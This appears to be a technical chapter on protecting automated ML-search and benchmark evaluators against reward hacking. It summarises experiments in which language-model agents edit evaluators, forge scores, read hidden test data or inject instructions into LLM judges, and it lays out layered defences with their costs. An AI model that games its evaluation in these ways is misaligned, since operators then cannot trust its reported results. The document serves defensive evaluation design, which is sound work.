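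## How the layers combine, and what they cost

Each layer prevents only some of the ways a score can go wrong, so the operator needs to know which ones remain possible when a layer is missing. In RewardHackingAgents, Atinafu and Cohen measured this for two layers, a protected evaluator and a ban on reading test data, by turning each on and off separately.

### Two defences, alone and together

In each run, a language model proposes edits to a fresh workspace, the system applies them, and then the training and evaluation scripts run. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from a table, classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and deciding whether sentences from the SST-2 dataset are positive or negative.

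The system locks the evaluator by taking the score from a clean copy outside the workspace. It denies access to test data by returning an error whenever something tries to open the test files during training. Atinafu and Cohen tried all four combinations, with each defense on or off, against a scripted attacker that always attempts both tampering and leakage, and against ordinary agents asked only to improve the metric.

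| Setting | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary agents compromise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two small models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), gave the same results. Each model had 120 scripted runs and 240 runs with ordinary agents in each setting. The ordinary agents made no logged attempt to read test data in any setting.

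Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control agent that changes nothing, and their detectors raised no false alarms in 960 runs. In 11 of the 240 control runs in the open setting, the reported score differed from the trusted one, so treating every mismatch as tampering would have produced 11 false alarms. They classed these runs as inconclusive because no file had changed and nothing had read the test data.

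In the control runs, the two defences together added about 2% to the median running time. With ordinary agents, locking the evaluator added 25 to 31%, with or without the data ban, while the ban alone added a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to ordinary agents triggering more evaluations, each with extra trusted checks.

### How far the result reaches

The 0% for tampering follows from the design, since edits to the workspace can't affect a score from an outside copy. It confirms that the software works. The finding that neither defence helped at all against the other kind of failure is more useful. Getting the same result with two models adds little independent confirmation, because the scripted attacks don't depend on the model.

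The ban on test data is weaker than the table suggests. The system enforces it inside the process that runs the training script, and its log can miss files read by other programs that the script starts. The zero for ordinary agents therefore means only that no reads were logged. Atinafu and Cohen also leave attacks on the operating system out of scope.

The 50% tampering rate for ordinary agents may not measure a general tendency. It pools two agent designs that ran equally often, with no breakdown by design, and one design that always edits the evaluator plus one that never does would give exactly 50%. If each run instead had an independent 50% chance of tampering, a group of 240 runs would contain exactly 120 tampered runs only about 5% of the time, and it would be practically impossible for all eight groups to do so. But the paper's abstract gives the rate as "≈50%", so the figures may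 be rounded. Independent 50% chances would put all eight groups between 45% and 55% about 40% of the time, so rounded figures can't show which explanation is right. If one design did always tamper, a different choice of agents could have produced any rate from 0 to 100%.

Any patch that changes the evaluation script also counts as an attempt, and a model as small as TinyLlama could make such a change by accident. Both models are far weaker than the agents in current search pipelines, and no run builds on the results of another. The experiment is good evidence that an operator needs both defences, but it provides little evidence of how often a capable search agent would try to get past them.

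### Fixing benchmarks with and without separation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied what happens when someone adds defences to an existing evaluator. Their system, BenchJack, audits a benchmark for ways to score without doing the task. A second coding agent then fixes what it finds, and BenchJack audits the result again. The audits look for eight types of flaw:

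| Flaw | Matching defence |
|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | Run the scorer elsewhere |
| The agent can reach the answers | Keep private data out of its sandbox |
| The evaluator executes text from the agent | Read the text as plain data |
| A language model acting as judge follows instructions in the answer | Mark off the answer clearly and cross-check verdicts with fixed rules |
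| Text matching is too loose | Require exact or nearly exact answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps | Test it with empty and wrong answers |
| The evaluator trusts output that the agent can influence | Compute the result on the trusted side |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Remove them |

Wang and colleagues also turned the list into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. Some take only minutes to answer. For example, an operator can run an agent that returns empty responses on every task and investigate any score above zero. Another question is whether the evaluator calls its validation functions, since a developer can import one and forget to use it.

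They tested the fixes on ten benchmarks. Before the fixes, BenchJack could exploit almost every task on nine of them, and somewhat fewer on AgentBench. After one round, the results differed widely:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks still exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 100% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 95% |
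| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 80% |
| NetArena | Network management | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 23% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 15% |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 8% |
| WebArena | Websites | 6% |

Wang and colleagues continued with the last four. After three rounds, all were below 10%, and OSWorld and WebArena had reached 0%. They report that the best predictor of whether fixes held was whether the data the scorer reads came from a different account, process or container than the agent's. Where the agent and the scorer shared one, the fixing agent could add obstacles but couldn't separate the two.

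One fix to MLE-bench moved the private answers out of the agent's container, which closed the original route but wasn't enough to protect the benchmark. The competition data are public and the container kept its network connection, so 74 of the 75 tasks were still exploitable. Only unpublished test data or tighter network restrictions would have helped.

Wang and colleagues credit SWE-bench Pro's read-only workspace, separate output directory and closed network for its lower share of exploitable tasks compared with SWE-bench Verified. But the comparison is uneven because the remaining exploits on SWE-bench Pro worked only on Python projects, and 465 of its 731 tasks use other languages, while SWE-bench Verified is all Python. Of SWE-bench Pro's 266 Python tasks, 64% were still exploitable, compared with 80% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified.

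The exploitable share can also fall because some tasks have become impossible to pass. One fix to OSWorld scores every task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine as zero, even if the agent solves it honestly. An operator who adds a defence should therefore rescore known good solutions as well as known exploits. The 0% figures mean only that BenchJack found no remaining exploits, and a stronger auditor might find some.

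### Which layer stops which failure

The table shows what each layer does by itself. "Forging the score" means changing the scorer in memory or writing a false result, and "editing the evaluator" means changing its files.

| Layer | Editing the evaluator | Forging the score | Reading private data | Looking up answers | Learning from feedback | Satisfying a faulty metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
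| Read-only evaluator or clean copy | Blocked | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Scorer outside the candidate's container | Reduced | Blocked | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Private data kept out of the sandboxes | Untouched | Untouched | Blocked for labels, reduced for inputs | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| No network for the candidate, model provider only for the agent | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
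| Limited scores and no error text | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched |
| Selection set used only after the search | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched |
| Output checks and a second measure | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |

Moving the scorer reduces edits and reads but doesn't prevent them all, because it restricts only the candidate. The search agent may still have the evaluator's files in its own workspace. Network limits reduce reads of private data by stopping a candidate from sending out its test inputs. They don't fully block lookups, because the answer may already be in an installed package or in the model's memory.

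Some layers also depend on others. The operator can't keep labels from a candidate that shares a process with the scorer. Withholding error text achieves little if the candidate can send the same text out over the network. The layers in the first three rows all depend on the sandbox, so one kernel flaw could defeat them all.

### The classifier in its protected layout

Suppose the operator of the spam classifier has 10,000 labelled emails. The agent gets 8,000 for training, and the operator hides 1,000 for scoring during the search and 1,000 for choosing the winner, the same proportions as in AIRA2. The files and permissions are now:

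```
agent's container            network: model provider only
  /work/      candidate.py, train.csv              writable
  /task/      description.txt, practice_score.py   read-only

candidate's container        no network, new for each submission
  /in/        runner.py, candidate.py,
              train.csv, test_inputs.csv           read-only
  /out/       guesses.json                         writable, 1 MB

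trusted host
  /trusted/   scorer.py, test_labels.csv,
              selection set, master copies of /in/
  archive     programs and visible scores          agent can read
  audit log   everything else                      operator only
```

The agent finishes its 412th program, tries it on some training emails it has held back, and calls the server's submission tool. The call contains no score. The server checks that the agent has submissions left and copies `candidate.py`, refusing symbolic links. It runs all further checks on the copy, which the agent can't change.

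The server then computes the SHA-256 hash of the program. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use this hash to identify candidates, so a resubmitted program never gets a second entry in the database. The classifier's server can also return the stored score instead of running the program again. Otherwise, an agent could resubmit a program with random behaviour until it got a lucky result. The limit on submissions is still necessary because an agent can change the hash by adding a comment.

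The candidate's container receives the program and fresh master copies of the other files. Any cleaning the agent did on its own `train.csv` has no effect here unless the cleaning code is in `candidate.py`. The program trains for three minutes and writes its guesses, then the server destroys the container.

A new scorer process checks that `guesses.json` holds exactly 1,000 strings, each either `spam` or `ordinary`. The program classified 800 of the 870 ordinary emails and 104 of the 130 spam emails correctly, so its score is

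$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{800}{870} + \frac{104}{130}\right) \approx 0.860$$

The server writes the program and its score to the archive. The audit log gets the two separate accuracies, the printed text, the running time and the hash of `scorer.py`. If someone later finds a bug in the scorer, the hash identifies which results to recompute.

The operator needs both records because the agent can read the archive. In AgentDiscover, each additional metric that the evaluator reports becomes part of the candidate's database entry, which the agent can read, so a number that a developer adds for debugging also gives the agent feedback.

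AgentDiscover records both the earlier programs an agent names as its sources and the programs the session log shows it retrieved. If a program turns out to be an exploit, reviewers can use the log to find later agents that read it but didn't name it as a source.

Finally, the agent receives two values, `valid` and `0.860`. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system, EvoTrias, whose evaluator similarly returns only validity, the score and summary metrics. When the search ends, the server runs the ten best programs on the selection set and picks the winner.

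### Running time and copied files

If the server takes one second to start and remove a container, testing 1,000 candidates takes about 17 minutes longer. That is less than 1% of the 50 hours they spend training at three minutes each. For a program that runs in 50 milliseconds, the same second is 20 times its running time. The operator can reduce this overhead by running many of a candidate's test cases in one container, but sharing a container between candidates would let one candidate leave files for the next.

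The 25 to 31% overhead that Atinafu and Cohen measured is a poor estimate for other pipelines, because the percentage depends on how long a run takes. A defence that adds 15 seconds of checks lengthens a one-minute run by 25% and a one-hour run by 0.4%.

Running several candidates at once offsets some of the delay. On the Signal Processing task, Ai and colleagues found that four parallel slots cut EvoTrias's total time by 74% compared with one, while the final score fell by less than 0.009. Eight slots saved only another 11 percentage points and lowered the score by 0.031. With more slots, agents start more candidates before they can see the results of those still running.

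The protected layout also requires training many classifiers twice, once when the agent tests them and again during scoring. This could double the computing time of a search whose candidates train for hours. The agent could instead submit trained weights in a safe format, but then the pipeline can't check which data they were trained on. Copying the weights also takes time and storage.

A read-only mount avoids copying the test data for each candidate. At 1 GB per second, copying 10 GB for each of 1,000 candidates would take nearly three hours in total.

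### Harder debugging

An agent that receives only `failed` may abandon a good idea because of a trivial mistake. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) treats malformed output as an ordinary failed solution, so one bad submission doesn't stop the rest of the evaluation. It also lists the fields that are wrong so the agent can fix them.

On hidden data, that list can leak information about the test inputs. The classifier returns 1,000 guesses, and each could be well formed or malformed depending on the email, so a full list of the malformed ones could reveal up to 1,000 bits in one reply. The operator should return the list only for practice data, where `practice_score.py` can apply the same format checks.

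Some failures will occur only on the hidden emails, for instance when one uses an unusual character encoding. The operator can find the cause in the audit log, write a new email with the same encoding, and add it to the practice data. This takes the operator's time, but it gives the agent a case to debug without revealing a test example.

Hiding the evaluator's code also has a drawback. Ai and colleagues compared visible and hidden evaluators on Signal Processing, using EvoTrias and CORAL with one and four agents. Access to the code raised scores by an average of 0.093 on the original test cases, 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds, and only 0.009 on signals and noise of different kinds.

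Ai and colleagues emphasise the inflated scores on the original cases, but more than half of the gain carried over to new signals of the same kinds, which is often what an operator wants. Part of the gain that carried over may come from a faulty metric. If their scorer rewards excessive smoothing, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues' version does, an agent that reads the scoring rule can raise its score on any signal without filtering better.

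The evidence is also limited, with three runs per setting on one task. On signals of different kinds, CORAL with one agent gained 0.066 from seeing the evaluator's code, while the other two systems each lost 0.020. On circle packing, where the evaluator checks one fixed problem, access to its code changed scores by less than 1%.

### Training data given up for hidden sets

The classifier's two hidden sets take up 2,000 of its 10,000 labelled emails. Halving both sets would return 1,000 emails to training, but it would also raise the standard error of each measured accuracy from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points for a classifier with an accuracy of 0.80.

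Small datasets make this choice much harder. With 200 labelled emails, a hidden set of 10% contains only 20, and a score measured on it has a standard error of about 9 points. A search guided by such scores would mostly select candidates that scored well by chance.

A pipeline with scarce data can use them better by dividing them into parts, called folds, and holding back a different fold in each run. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), an agent's workspace contains only the training data for its run, and the system scores the submitted script on a fold the agent never sees. Runs that hold back different folds must not share an archive, because the hidden labels of one run are training labels in another.

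The pipeline can also rotate the folds within each evaluation. With five folds of 40 emails, it trains the candidate five times, each time on 160 emails, and tests it on the other 40. All 200 labels then count towards the score, and the standard error falls to roughly 3 points. However, the agent can't see any of the 200 emails, so it has to work from a description and made-up examples. Each fold also needs a new container, because the training data for one fold include the test labels for the others.
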